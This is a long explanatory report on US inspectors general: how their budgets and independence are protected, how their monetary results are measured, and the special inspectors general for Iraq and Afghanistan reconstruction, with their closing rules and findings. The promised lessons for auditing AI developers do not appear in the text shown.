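# Inspectors general whose mandates and money are set by legislatures: independence, effectiveness, and lessons for auditing AI developers

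## What an inspector general is and how Congress pays for one

An inspector general (IG) in the United States federal government is an official who audits and investigates an agency or programme and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The IG leads an office of inspector general (OIG), which has a staff and a budget. In July 2026, seventy OIGs operated under statute, at bodies ranging from the Department of Defense to the National Endowment for the Arts. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) sets standards and trains staff for all of them. CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 lists a workforce of about 13,800 and a combined budget of about $3.9 billion, which excludes the intelligence agencies' offices.

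An inspector general depends on two kinds of law. A permanent statute grants formal powers, such as the right to demand records, issue subpoenas and publish reports. A spending law, normally a new one each year, pays for the people who use those powers. An office can lose much of its working capacity, which consists of money, staff, leadership and access, while keeping all its formal powers in law.

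### The 1978 Act and its reason

Congress created an "Inspector General and Comptroller" at the State Department in 1959, and the Kennedy administration set up an inspector general at the Department of Agriculture in 1962 without a statute. Some other agencies had audit and investigation units under their own managers. In the mid-1970s a House committee found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and weaknesses in the units that should have caught it. The committee recommended putting those units under one official who ran no programmes and reported directly to the secretary. Congress used that model for the department in 1976 and for the new Department of Energy in 1977, then applied it more widely in the Inspector General Act of 1978, which created 12 inspectors general.

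Congress created inspectors general because an auditor who answers to a programme's manager has reason to go easy on the programme. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) quotes the Senate committee that considered the 1978 bill as saying the new office would remove "the inherent conflict of interest" in having officials control the audits of their own work.

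Congress has substantially amended the Act four times. In 1988 it extended the model to smaller agencies and gave the inspectors general of the larger ones their own appropriations accounts. In 2008 it founded CIGIE, added protections for the offices' budgets and required notice to Congress before an inspector general is removed. The 2016 amendments strengthened the offices' access to agency records and let them match databases across agencies without the usual privacy-law procedure. The most recent amendments, in 2022, tightened the rules on removal, on forced leave and on who may fill a vacancy.

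### Two lines of reporting

An inspector general works inside the agency. The Act puts the inspector general under the "general supervision" of the agency's head but forbids the head to prevent or stop an audit or investigation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Oversight of Offices of Inspector General* (2021), inspectors general are in practice supervised more lightly than other officials as a result. However, some agency heads, including the secretary of defense and the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, can keep an inspector general away from certain national-security matters if they notify Congress.

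The inspector general's second reporting line is to Congress, and routine reports go through the agency head. Twice a year the inspector general sends the head a report on the office's work, including recommendations that the agency has not carried out. The head has 30 days to forward it to the relevant committees and may add comments but may not change the text. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems the deadline is seven days, and officials call the document a seven-day letter.

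Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, lists an inspector general's powers. An inspector general may see all of the agency's records that relate to its programmes, despite any other law, unless Congress has passed one that expressly names inspectors general and limits their access. The office can subpoena documents from companies and private individuals, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. It can take sworn statements, hire its own staff and go directly to the head of the agency. At most large agencies, its investigators may also carry firearms and make arrests.

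An inspector general cannot subpoena a federal agency or order it to do anything. If officials refuse to hand over records, the statutory remedy is to report the refusal to the head of the agency, who may be responsible for it. Congress has at times used a spending law to bar an agency from using its money to deny access. The inspector general can recommend changes, and a 1994 law gives the agency head six months to decide on each audit recommendation and a year from the report to finish acting on it. The penalty for missing the second deadline is disclosure in the inspector general's semiannual report.

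### Four types

The Congressional Research Service sorts inspectors general into four types. The 33 "establishment" inspectors general cover Cabinet departments and the larger agencies; the president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and the president can remove them. At 30 "designated federal entities", mostly boards, commissions and government corporations such as Amtrak, the head of the entity appoints the inspector general and can remove them, although a board needs a two-thirds majority for removal. Seven more offices have their own statutes. Five serve legislative-branch bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Capitol Police, and two serve the Central Intelligence Agency and the intelligence community as a whole.

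A special inspector general is a temporary official whom Congress creates to follow one programme or pool of money, often across several agencies. The post differs from other inspectors general in its jurisdiction, meaning the programmes and money it may examine. When the United States was paying to rebuild Afghanistan, the Pentagon's inspector general could examine only the Pentagon's share of the work, while the special inspector general could examine all of it. But the office has a sunset, a date or condition in the law at which it closes unless Congress acts. Every such office had closed by July 2026. The title can mislead, because the defence law for fiscal 2024 also gave it to the Pentagon's permanent inspector general, as an added duty covering aid to Ukraine.

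### The path of the money

The budget process for a permanent office in the executive branch has five steps, and the law protects the office unevenly along the way.

The budget process begins when the inspector general sends the agency head an estimate. The estimate must include the total requested, an amount for training with a certification that this amount is enough, and a contribution to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE).

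The agency head then sends a proposed budget to the president. The head may ask for less than the inspector general wanted, but must state a total for the inspector general's office and pass on any comments the inspector general has made.

At the third step the president sends a budget to Congress. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares it, can cut the inspector general's figure again. By law, the budget must show the inspector general's original estimate beside the president's request, so that Congress can see the cut. If the inspector general concludes that the president's figure would "substantially inhibit" the work of the office, the budget must also include the inspector general's comments. These disclosures depend on the president's compliance, and in 2018 the minority staff of a Senate committee questioned whether the White House was following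 the rule consistently.

Congress decides the amount at the fourth step by passing an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum for a stated purpose and period. It may give more or less than anyone asked for. The law requires a separate account for each of the 33 establishment offices and the two intelligence offices, so the agency cannot spend the inspector general's money on something else without going through the formal procedures for shifting funds, which involve the appropriations committees. The 30 offices at designated federal entities and the five in the legislative branch have no such guarantee, and their money is normally part of the parent body's account.

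Congress can still appropriate a specific sum for one of these offices. Evidently it often does, because CIGIE counts only 22 offices without dedicated appropriations. The president's fiscal 2026 budget proposed dedicated money for seven of the 22. Past statutes creating special inspectors general did not require separate accounts either, though in practice Congress could give them their own accounts.

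The last step is apportionment, in which OMB releases appropriated or collected money for an agency to use. It gets less attention than the other steps because it is usually routine. But until OMB apportions the money, an office with a full appropriation in its own account has nothing new to spend. The budget section of the Inspector General Act covers the process only up to the president's request to Congress and has no rule on apportionment. A separate account keeps the agency from taking an inspector general's money but does not stop OMB from withholding it. In September 2025, OMB declined to apportion CIGIE's funds, which shut the council down for more than a month.

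CIGIE addresses the fourth step in its *Legislative Priorities and Initiatives*. It asks Congress to give every office a separate funding level, even if it is only a line in the parent agency's appropriation setting aside "no less than" a stated amount, and money that stays available for two years or longer.

### How the rules came about

Few of these protections existed at the start. The 1978 Act had no provisions on how an inspector general would get staff or money, and the offices went through their agencies' ordinary budget procedures. In 1983 Jack Brooks, the chairman of a House subcommittee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, whether those procedures threatened the offices' independence. GAO interviewed inspectors general and budget officials at 17 agencies and reported its findings in *Impact Of Administrative Budget Procedures On Independence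 Of Offices Of Inspector General* (1984).

They found pressure at each stage. Four agencies (Health and Human Services, Labor, NASA and the Agency for International Development) capped what the inspector general could request. Nine agencies sent the request through a panel or several layers of review, where officials whom the inspector general audited, or who competed with the inspector general for money, could recommend a lower figure. At the Commerce Department, the inspector general wanted $700,000 and 12 more people to audit over 900 data-processing systems. The budget office sent its analysis of the request up through an assistant secretary who was responsible for a unit that worked on such systems, and the deputy secretary refused the increase.

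Inspectors general could also lose money after Congress had voted it. Only seven of the 17 offices had separate accounts. The Agency for International Development pooled its inspector general's money with other agency funds. When the inspector general proposed using $500,000 from a contracting budget in Cairo to move staff to Honduras, the agency's controller wanted a more precise estimate, withheld approval, and reprogrammed the $500,000 to other parts of the agency. Three other offices with pooled money had lost funds this way in recent years.

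The Small Business Administration's inspector general had 130 full-time staff and asked for 206. The agency's head sent OMB a request for 192. The budget that reached Congress funded 130 staff, and GAO found no sign that Congress knew of either larger number.

It is less clear how much harm all this did. GAO found no evidence that the procedures had prevented any specific audit or investigation, and much of its argument concerns the appearance of a conflict of interest. Yet the Small Business Administration's inspector general had warned the agency that the office was already missing annual audits required by law. A staff shortage can leave audits undone without anyone forbidding them, so looking only for blocked audits would miss this kind of harm.

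GAO recommended that agency heads see the inspector general's unmodified request and make the decision themselves, that Congress set a funding floor for offices with pooled money, and that committees call each inspector general to testify on the office's budget. The agencies changed their procedures to meet the first recommendation. GAO had little basis for marking the other two as implemented. It did so after one House committee had asked the appropriations committees for support and its staff had said that no further action would follow. In 1988, Congress gave the larger offices separate accounts, which protected them more than a floor would have. The budget protections of 2008 dealt with vanishing requests by showing Congress the inspector general's original estimate. No general law sets a floor for the remaining offices, so CIGIE is still asking for one four decades after GAO recommended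 it.

GAO's second major statement on independence, *Inspectors General* (2020), was a letter to Congress that dealt little with money and was written while several reform bills were pending. It started from government auditing standards, under which an audit office inside the body it audits can count as independent if the law protects its hiring, the scope of its work and its reports, and requires the agency to explain to the legislature if the office's head is removed. Inspectors general must also look for threats to their own objectivity, such as close ties to a manager or fear of dismissal. GAO worried most about acting inspectors general who kept a management job in the same agency, since staff might stop reporting wrongdoing to someone who could pass their names to the boss.

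Much of what GAO suggested in that letter became law in 2022:

- The president must now give Congress detailed reasons 30 days before removing an inspector general, a duty that President Trump disregarded in removing 18 of them in early 2025.
- The law limits when an inspector general can be put on leave.
- An acting inspector general must come from within the inspector general community. GAO had wanted the office's own deputy to take over in every case where there was one; Congress let the president choose someone else who has served at least 90 days of the past year in such an office, after notice.
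- The president must report to Congress when a post stays vacant for a long period without a nominee.

The largest proposal, to allow removal only for cause, such as neglect of duty, failed, although GAO had suggested that Congress consider it. The inspector general of the Postal Service has that protection, but almost no other does. It is uncertain whether Congress could still extend it after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about for-cause protection of other officials.

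### Measuring what the offices achieve

Inspectors general report their results mainly in dollars, and the Act defines some of the categories. "Questioned costs" are sums already spent that auditors think were improper or lacked support. "Funds to be put to better use" are sums an agency could save or redirect if it followed a recommendation. CIGIE adds a third category, "investigative receivables and recoveries", which covers fines, restitution, settlements and forfeitures from criminal and civil cases, plus voluntary repayments. The monetary impact is the sum of all three.

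For fiscal 2024, CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* (2025) lists $52.7 billion from audit recommendations and $18.4 billion from investigations. The total, $71.1 billion, is about $18 for every dollar of the offices' $3.9 billion in budgets. The Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee cited "an $18 return for every dollar invested" in a 2025 report condemning that year's removals of inspectors general. The figure has since become a standard argument for protecting the offices.

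It is a poor estimate of return. Nearly three quarters of the $71.1 billion consists of recommendations, which an agency may reject or ignore. The investigative part alone comes to about $4.70 per dollar, and even there CIGIE counts what courts ordered during the year, whether or not the defendant has paid.

Some or all of the money counted as questioned costs may have been well spent. In fiscal 2025, for example, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported $548 million in unsupported costs in a relief programme for farm and food workers because the department lacked sufficient evidence that 15 grantees had used the money for authorised purposes.

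Figures in the Senate staff report show that an inspector general's recommendations do not always lead to savings. In fiscal 2024, auditors and evaluators at the Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general identified $2.9 billion in questioned costs and better uses of funds. The possible savings from that office's unimplemented recommendations, old and new, were $34.4 billion, nearly 12 times as much.

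The totals also jump about from year to year in a way that a measure of performance should not. CIGIE's tables give the following, in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Funds to be put to better use | Questioned costs | Investigative receivables and recoveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 40.8 |
| 2023 | 74.6 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 93.1 |
| 2024 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 18.4 | 71.2 |
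| 2025 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 65.6 |

Between 2019 and 2023 the total more than doubled, while successful prosecutions fell from 5,644 to 4,318. A few large findings can change the total considerably. In fiscal 2024 the Social Security Administration's inspector general accounted for $12.4 billion, about a sixth of the national total, and almost all of it came from audits.

A causal estimate would require knowing how much the government would have lost, or recovered anyway, without the inspectors general, and nobody has measured that. Some of the credit also belongs to others, since many investigations are joint efforts with other law enforcement agencies. The audit totals include work by the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which more than one office may report. The ratio is also an average over the whole budget, so it doesn't show what the next $100 million would bring in, or what a cut of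 that size would lose.

Some of the errors understate the offices' value. The dollar total excludes fraud that the offices deter and assigns no value to findings about safety or conduct. For example, an inquiry into harassment at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examined five senior officials, none of whom still works there, but added nothing to the total. The $18 figure is therefore best read as a sign that the offices find a lot of questionable spending for their size.

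Doubts about these statistics arose soon after they were first published. In *Budget Implications of Savings Reported in the Third Summary Report* (1982), GAO credited the inspectors general with clearer definitions than before but still asked for better disclosure. In June 2024, CIGIE published a toolkit, written by more than 50 people from over 20 offices, to make the offices' estimates of monetary impact consistent. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 relabeled the headline total from "monetary accomplishments" to "potential savings" but kept the ratio, now $17 to $1.

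Some critics think the offices count the wrong things, so consistent counting would not satisfy them. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group, has compared the usual approach to counting the people who attend a job-training course instead of those who go on to get and keep a job. Some audits do cover results. In 2018 the Labor Department's inspector general concluded that Job Corps, a training programme, could not show that it had helped its trainees into meaningful work in the fields they had trained for. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has made a similar complaint about the offices' reviews of one another, which check whether an office followed professional standards but not how good or effective its work was.

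## Iraq: an inspector general created by a spending law and nearly closed by a defence law

The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR) was the first of the temporary inspectors general. Between November 2003 and January 2008, Congress enacted seven versions of the rule for closing it, and one of them nearly ended the office six years early.

The Coalition Provisional Authority, a US-run occupation government, ruled Iraq from May 2003 to June 2004. It paid for its early projects mostly with seized Iraqi cash and oil revenue, and at first had no independent auditor. In November 2003 the U.S. Congress passed an emergency spending law, Public Law 108-106, which put $18.4 billion into an Iraq Relief and Reconstruction Fund. Section 3001 created an inspector general for the authority, with the powers of a permanent inspector general and $75 million that stayed available until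 spent. The secretary of defense, after consulting the secretary of state, appointed Stuart Bowen, a former aide to President Bush, who held the post until the office closed.

Section 3001 required the office to close six months after the authority did. Nine days after signing the law, Bush announced that the authority would hand power to Iraqis at the end of June 2004, so the office had to close by late December. Yet agencies did not have the $18.4 billion under contract until early May. According to the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction's *Final Report to the United States Congress* (2013), staff on loan from other agencies began leaving that summer. The office had 104 people at the end of July and fewer than 24 by the autumn, although it still had all the powers Congress had given it.

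On October 28, 2004, Congress renamed the office SIGIR and attached it to the reconstruction fund instead of the authority, under Section 1203 of the *Ronald W. Reagan National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2005*. SIGIR could now trace the fund's money into any department that spent it, which no inspector general had been able to do before. Rebuilding the staff took time, and in January 2005 SIGIR had 39 people, nine of them in Iraq.

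### Seven closing rules

The 2004 law also set a rule for closing the office based on how much of the money agencies had "obligated", meaning legally committed, usually by signing a contract. Agencies expend money when they pay it out.

| Signed | Law and section | When the office closes |
|---|---|---|
| November 6, 2003 | Public Law 108-106, section 3001 | 6 months after the occupation authority ends |
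| October 28, 2004 | Public Law 108-375, section 1203 | 10 months after agencies obligate 80% of the $18.4 billion |
| November 14, 2005 | Public Law 109-102, section 599 | 10 months after agencies expend 80% of it |
| October 17, 2006 | Public Law 109-364, section 1054 | October 1, 2007 |
| December 20, 2006 | Public Law 109-440, section 2 | 10 months after agencies expend 80% of the fund, counting all fiscal 2006 money for rebuilding Iraq |
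| May 25, 2007 | Public Law 110-28, section 3801 | Same formula, also counting fiscal 2007 money |
| January 28, 2008 | Public Law 110-181, section 1221 | 180 days after unspent money for rebuilding Iraq, from any year, falls below $250 million |

The 2004 rule let the secretaries of state and defense, whose departments SIGIR audited, determine when agencies had obligated 80% of the fund. It would also have started the countdown to SIGIR's closure early. Agencies had obligated $14.2 billion, or 77%, by August 10, 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2005), and SIGIR had set up its team of site inspectors only that June.

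Section 599 of Public Law 109-102 (2005) dealt with this by replacing the word "obligated" with "expended". (SIGIR's final report wrongly adds that the change cut the ten months to 180 days.) The Project on Government Oversight's *359 Days Of Iraq Reconstruction Oversight To Go?* estimated that the new wording would keep the office open until the middle or end of fiscal 2007.

### The fixed date and its repeal

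Section 1054 of the *John Warner National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2007* widened SIGIR's jurisdiction to all fiscal 2006 money for rebuilding Iraq, regardless of which account held it. It also required the office to close on October 1, 2007, less than a year after the act became law, with three more months to hand its work to the inspectors general of the Defense Department, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

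It is still unclear who wanted the date. House and Senate negotiators settled the text in private, and Government Executive could not establish who had proposed the date (*Iraq reconstruction oversight office to expand, then disband*, 2006). The Washington Times (2006) reported that Congress had acted at the Bush administration's behest. In a chronology, the office of Senator Russ Feingold, a Democrat who campaigned for SIGIR, blames House Republicans for inserting it at the last minute.

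Duncan Hunter, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, denied this in the December 8 debate (Congressional Record, 2006). He told the House that the provision went into the draft in August and that representatives of both parties in both chambers had signed it. Ike Skelton, the committee's senior Democrat, had opposed the date but agreed that the negotiators had handled it openly. Skelton had no reason to cover for Hunter, so the account of a last-minute insertion is probably wrong. This does not settle whether the White House had asked for the date.

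Hunter defended the date as merely simplifying the formula. Agencies had spent about 75% of the money by November 2006, so ten months after the 80% mark would fall in about October 2007 anyway. SIGIR's spokesman, Jim Mitchell, had roughly estimated that the formula's date would fall a year later.

After press reports about the clause, Feingold and Susan Collins, a Republican senator, introduced a bill to restore the formula. Government Executive's *Legislators seek longer life for Iraq oversight office* (2006) reported that the Senate first approved it in mid-November as an amendment to another bill. The Senate then passed a separate bill on December 6, and the House followed two days later. Robert Gates, the incoming defence secretary, had endorsed keeping the office, as had the Iraq Study Group, an outside panel reviewing the war. Hunter did not oppose the bill. Bush signed the *Iraq Reconstruction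 Accountability Act of 2006* on December 20, nine weeks after signing the law that set the date.

### How the formula moves

Hunter and Mitchell were a year apart on what one formula would produce. Some invented spending rates show how easily that can happen.

In mid-November 2006, 75% of the $18.4 billion fund had been spent. Agencies had to pay out another $920 million to reach 80%. At $460 million a month, they would reach it in mid-January 2007 and the office would close in mid-November. At half that pace, they would reach it in mid-March and the office would close in January 2008. Halving the rate of spending would keep the office open two months longer.

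Adding the fiscal 2006 money to the calculation has a much larger effect. If that money comes to $5 billion and agencies have spent none of it, the total rises to $23.4 billion and the 80% mark to $18.7 billion. Agencies would then have to pay out another $4.9 billion to reach the mark, which would take nearly 11 months at the faster rate, and the office would close in August 2008. If Mitchell was counting the newer money, that could explain most of the gap with Hunter.

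Relabelling can also bring the date forward. If Congress had moved $1.15 billion of unspent money to an account with another name, and the calculation had left it out, the share spent would have risen from 75% to 80% that day, and the ten months would have started without any new payment to a contractor.

Some money fell outside the closing rule because of how it was labelled, though there is no evidence that anyone intended this. For fiscal 2005 Congress put $5.7 billion for Iraq's security forces into a Defense Department account outside the reconstruction fund. The 2006 and 2007 laws brought later years' money under SIGIR but not the $5.7 billion. That money came under SIGIR and the closing rule only with the 2008 law, which covered every year and every account.

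### What each trigger rewards

Tying the office's closure to obligations rewards agencies for signing contracts quickly, and hasty contracts were one of the main risks in Iraq. It also closes the office before much of the work exists. Tying closure to expenditure keeps the auditor in place while contractors are billing, and an agency that spends slowly keeps its auditor for longer. But the auditor can then keep the office open longer by holding up payments. There is no sign that SIGIR did this, and it later asked to close.

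A fixed closing date is simple and lets everyone plan the handover. But a manager who dislikes an audit can delay a contract or a response to a records request until the auditor has gone. Staff also start looking for other jobs well before the date, as they did in 2004.

The final rule, in section 3001 as the U.S. Congress amended it in 2008, started the countdown to closure when less than $250 million remained, under half of one percent of the roughly $51 billion in the five main reconstruction funds. An 80% rule would have started it with about $10 billion unspent. Under the final rule, new appropriations postpone the closing date, which is sensible while rebuilding continues. It works less well when rebuilding gradually becomes ordinary foreign aid and the balance may never run down. Two of the accounts that SIGIR oversaw were still receiving new money for Iraq in fiscal 2013.

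SIGIR and the Office of Management and Budget proposed closing SIGIR in December 2012. Congress refused, and after negotiation it had SIGIR finish its audits in 2012 and its investigations by the end of September 2013.

### What the office produced

SIGIR completed 220 audits and 170 inspections, and its 639 investigations led to 112 indictments and 90 convictions. It cost about $245 million over nearly ten years, and its staff peaked at 142 in 2009. Most of its money came through the account of the State Department's inspector general, one of the offices due to take over its work, but Congress consistently met its funding requests.

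The inspections found problems that an audit of documents would have missed. At al-Sumelat, west of Baghdad, a contractor's report and a US government study both listed a $743,650 water pipeline as 100% complete. SIGIR's team found a long ditch holding mostly unconnected pipes, and the government stopped paying. SIGIR also found that the State Department did not know what it had received for the roughly $1.2 billion it had paid DynCorp, a company training Iraqi police. A full audit of the invoices followed, and the government recovered $600 million.

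SIGIR's work had produced four convictions by October 2006 and only eight by July 2008, so at least 82 of the 90 came after October 1, 2007, the date on which the office would have closed. Other agencies might have won some of these cases without SIGIR, since they worked on many of them jointly and Army investigators committed the most resources. But a rule that ties an office's closing date to spending doesn't allow for the years it takes to build fraud cases.

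Estimates of the money saved are much less reliable. According to the Congressional Record (2006), a speaker in the Senate on November 13, 2006, credited SIGIR with $25 of financial impact for every dollar of its $72 million cost, which implies $1.8 billion. Less than four weeks later, Skelton put the savings and potential benefits at $405 million. In 2013 SIGIR claimed $1.8 billion for its whole life, or about $7 for every dollar it cost. That total uses the same three categories as the permanent offices: $973 million that agencies could put to better use, $640 million in questioned costs, and $192 million in seizures and court-ordered penalties. The $192 million is the firmest of the three figures, and it is less than the office cost.

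It is also hard to say how much an audit contributed when an agency changes course. The State Department planned to send 350 advisers to Iraq's police and ended up with 36. SIGIR's final report credits its audits with helping to end the programme and save billions, but it also lists the Iraqi interior ministry's lack of interest and poor security as reasons for the cut. In 2011 the department made the audits harder to carry out by barring its managers from answering SIGIR directly and sending every reply through Washington, which added weeks. After Bowen wrote to the secretary of state and copied several committees of Congress, the information began to arrive.

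SIGIR's last audit estimated that at least $8 billion was wasted, roughly 13% of the $60 billion that the United States spent. The final report repeats the figure without a calculation, and it is hard to see how anyone could have added it up case by case. The same audit found that agencies had no common definition of a "project", that their cost figures often conflicted, and that their databases omitted 15% of the obligations from the original fund. SIGIR had also tested more than 180,000 payments, worth about $40 billion. Its interim reports, based on the first 108,000, found few specific problems in how agencies paid invoices, but controls were so weak that nobody could be sure what the money had bought. Since nobody can check the $8 billion figure, it is best treated as the informed judgement of people who had spent nine years examining the spending.

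### The case for closing it

The case for closing SIGIR was that it duplicated the permanent inspectors general at the Defense Department, the State Department and USAID, who had the same basic powers. Hunter said in 2006 that he would object to keeping a team in place with "nothing for them to do" once the money had gone. SIGIR's low cost, about $25 million a year against a $60 billion reconstruction programme, is a weak argument for keeping it, because the same comparison would justify almost any number of auditors.

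The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR) could trace money from one agency to another, which no permanent office could do. Other oversight agencies could not order their auditors into a war zone, whereas SIGIR made service in Iraq a condition of employment. It could also hire retired federal auditors without stopping their pensions, and its auditors averaged 24 years of experience. A rocket killed one of them, Paul Converse, in Baghdad in 2008.

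USAID's inspector general also kept people in Baghdad throughout, so the point about staff needs some qualification. The point about jurisdiction is stronger, and Congress used the same cross-agency model for Afghanistan in January 2008.

By 2012 the case for closing SIGIR was much stronger. The last US troops had left, SIGIR was down to 61 people by that October, and Bowen had concluded that the permanent offices could take over the remaining work. Still, the extra months that Congress insisted on were productive, as convictions from SIGIR's investigations rose from 75 in October 2012 to 90 by September 2013.

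## Afghanistan: seventeen years of audits and a fixed closing date

The January 2008 defence law that set SIGIR's last closing rule also created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). The president appointed its head without a Senate vote, and the office belonged to no department. As SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) points out, no agency head could cancel its audits or investigations.

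SIGAR had the usual powers of an inspector general and could use them to examine reconstruction money from any department. The law counted any major contract, grant or other funding as reconstruction if it went to build infrastructure in Afghanistan, set up its institutions, or "provide products or services to the people of Afghanistan". SIGAR had to report to Congress every quarter on what agencies were doing with the money. These reports ran from October 2008 to July 2025 and combined figures from 44 accounts.

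### SIGAR and the Pentagon's inspector general

The Pentagon controlled $93.2 billion of the reconstruction money, the State Department $24.2 billion, and USAID and other agencies $30.9 billion. The Pentagon's inspector general could therefore follow only the Pentagon's share, which was well over half. SIGAR could examine work that involved several agencies, such as the American work on the Afghan courts, which involved the State Department, USAID, the Pentagon and the Justice Department. But it had no authority over the $763 billion that the United States spent on fighting the war, which was the responsibility of the Pentagon's inspector general.

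SIGAR could audit across departments, but it still relied on their accounts. Between 2005 and 2022 the Pentagon moved $47.5 billion from its main fund for the Afghan security forces into a trust fund and wrongly recorded the transfers as spending. SIGAR repeated the figures to Congress quarter after quarter. The Pentagon's inspector general found the error in June 2023. SIGAR estimates that the accounts overstate spending by at least $2.9 billion and perhaps by $9.1 billion.

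There is little sign that SIGAR duplicated the work of the permanent inspectors general, although critics of SIGIR had argued that a special inspector general does so. SIGAR planned its audits jointly with the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and USAID. GAO compared the offices' work in 2017 and found no SIGAR report with the same objectives as another office's.

### The final audit

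The 2008 law required SIGAR to produce a "final forensic audit report" before it closed, and the office published it on December 3, 2025. (Arroyo (2025), in *Special Inspector General Publishes Afghanistan Audit*, traces the requirement to the 2025 defence law, which set the closing date.)

According to the audit, Congress appropriated $144.7 billion for reconstruction from 2002 until the Afghan government fell in August 2021, and about $3.5 billion more between then and June 2025, mostly for humanitarian aid, for a total of $148.2 billion. The larger figure is better for describing everything SIGAR oversaw, and the smaller one for describing the attempt to build an Afghan state, though both include about $16 billion for running embassies and agencies, which SIGAR had no authority to audit. Agencies committed $122.3 billion to reconstruction itself.

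To add up the waste, fraud and abuse, a team of auditors, investigators and analysts reviewed 793 of SIGAR's reports and 659 closed investigations. They used GAO's definitions, under which waste means spending "carelessly, extravagantly, or to no purpose" and need not break any law. They gave each instance a low and a high dollar value where they could, and included instances with no clear value in the count.

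| Category and where SIGAR found it | Instances | Value in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Waste, in performance reports | 730 | 23.2 to 26.2 |
| Waste, in financial audits | 352 | Close to zero (by subtraction) |
| Waste, in closed investigations | 78 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Fraud | 118 | 0.6 |
| Abuse | 49 | 1.3 |
| Total | 1,327 | 26.0 to 29.2 |

Fraud makes up about 2% of the money. Almost half of the lower total comes from two policies whose spending SIGAR counted entirely as waste. It included the $7.3 billion spent on fighting the drug trade because Afghanistan was still growing more than 90% of the world's opium in 2018. It also included $4.7 billion for "stabilisation", projects intended to win over districts after troops had driven insurgents out. Both are defensible judgements that a policy failed, but auditors could not have saved that money by checking invoices.

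The total is also not an estimate of how much of the $148.2 billion the United States wasted. SIGAR examined only some of the spending, often because something looked wrong. It says that the true waste on buildings and equipment is almost certainly higher than the $2.4 billion it found. But in late 2024, three years after the Taliban took over, it inspected 90 roads, schools, hospitals and other civilian projects that had cost at least $1.4 billion, and 78 were working and in use as intended.

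### Recoveries and cost

SIGAR's investigations led to 171 convictions and about $1.67 billion in fines, forfeitures, settlements, recoveries and savings. One case concerned Hikmatullah Shadman, an Afghan trucking contractor who bribed his way to more than a third of the supply runs in Kandahar and overcharged by as much as $52 million. By the time Afghan officials acted on a US court order to seize his bank accounts, most of the money had gone to Dubai and elsewhere. SIGAR and the Justice Department then pursued the New York banks that handled transfers for the foreign banks, and recovered $25 million.

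The audits produced another $2.5 billion in savings, mostly money that agencies decided not to spend. After SIGAR questioned a $4.7 billion building plan for the Afghan forces in 2013, the Pentagon dropped $600 million of it. In 2019 SIGAR doubted that the Afghan air force could operate 159 Black Hawk helicopters. A Senate subcommittee then recommended cutting $463 million from the next year's purchase, and the Pentagon reduced the order to 53. Some of the savings are less certain, because SIGAR sometimes multiplied an agency's reported annual saving by the years remaining on a contract.

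SIGAR puts its total savings at $4.6 billion, which includes $418 million that the government may collect from Douglas Edelman, a defence contractor who pleaded guilty to tax crimes in 2025.

The final audit gives only a combined cost of $788.8 million for SIGAR and the Afghan work of the State Department's and USAID's inspectors general. Dividing the $1.67 billion by that cost gives $2.10 for every dollar, and dividing the whole $4.6 billion gives $5.80. SIGAR's own ratios must be higher, because the combined cost includes two other offices. But the $1.67 billion includes savings as well as money collected, and SIGAR shared many of its cases with other agencies. A return of more than two to one is about as much as the evidence supports.

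In financial audits for SIGAR, accounting firms examined $10.2 billion of contractors' costs and questioned $541 million. SIGAR had no power to disallow costs, and agencies agreed to recover only $35 million, or about 6% of the amount questioned. Some contractors produced receipts that they had not shown the auditors. In other cases, the agency had approved the cost beforehand or decided that it had received the service, even if not at the best price.

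SIGAR's yearly monetary impact is a poor measure of its worth. In fiscal 2024 that impact was $4.9 million, all from audits, according to the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In the same year, SIGAR reported that organisations delivering American aid had paid at least $10.9 million in taxes to the Taliban-controlled government, and that the US agencies funding the aid had not known about millions of dollars of those taxes.

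### The soldiers who did not exist

The Pentagon paid the Afghan government more than $3 billion for the salaries of soldiers and police. Afghan commanders stole from this money by keeping men on the rolls who had left or never existed and pocketing their pay. SIGAR audited the payroll four times in 11 years.

In April 2011 SIGAR found that the interior ministry, which ran the police, had no reliable records of who worked for it. In January 2015 it reported "ghost" employees and inflated salaries in the police, and three months later it found the same in the army. The Pentagon spent $64 million on a new personnel and payroll system. In July 2022, after the war, SIGAR reported that the system had never worked as intended and that the Pentagon had made at least $232 million in improper payments. SIGAR puts the overpayment for the whole period at more than $500 million, and probably higher.

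Besides the wasted wages, the missing men meant that Washington had no reliable count of Afghan forces. In April and July 2021 President Biden defended the withdrawal by citing an Afghan force of 300,000. On August 14, the day before the government fell, the payroll system listed 112,924 police, 93.5% of them present for duty, although the Taliban held most of the country. Khalid Payenda, who had been acting finance minister, later guessed that the army and police together had 40,000 to 50,000 real members at best. Payenda had served in the government that collected the money, and his figure is only one man's estimate, but nobody in Washington could have refuted it because the Pentagon did not know the true number either. The Pentagon still kept asking Congress for billions of dollars based on the rolls.

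SIGAR found the problem with the rolls early and reported it publicly and repeatedly, but the agency responsible fixed only the software. Checking the rolls properly would have meant counting men at remote posts, and from 2013 danger increasingly kept SIGAR's staff from travelling. Pentagon officials in Afghanistan also changed every six to nine months, so those who received an audit had usually left before anyone could tell whether its advice had worked.

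### Why seventeen years of findings changed so little

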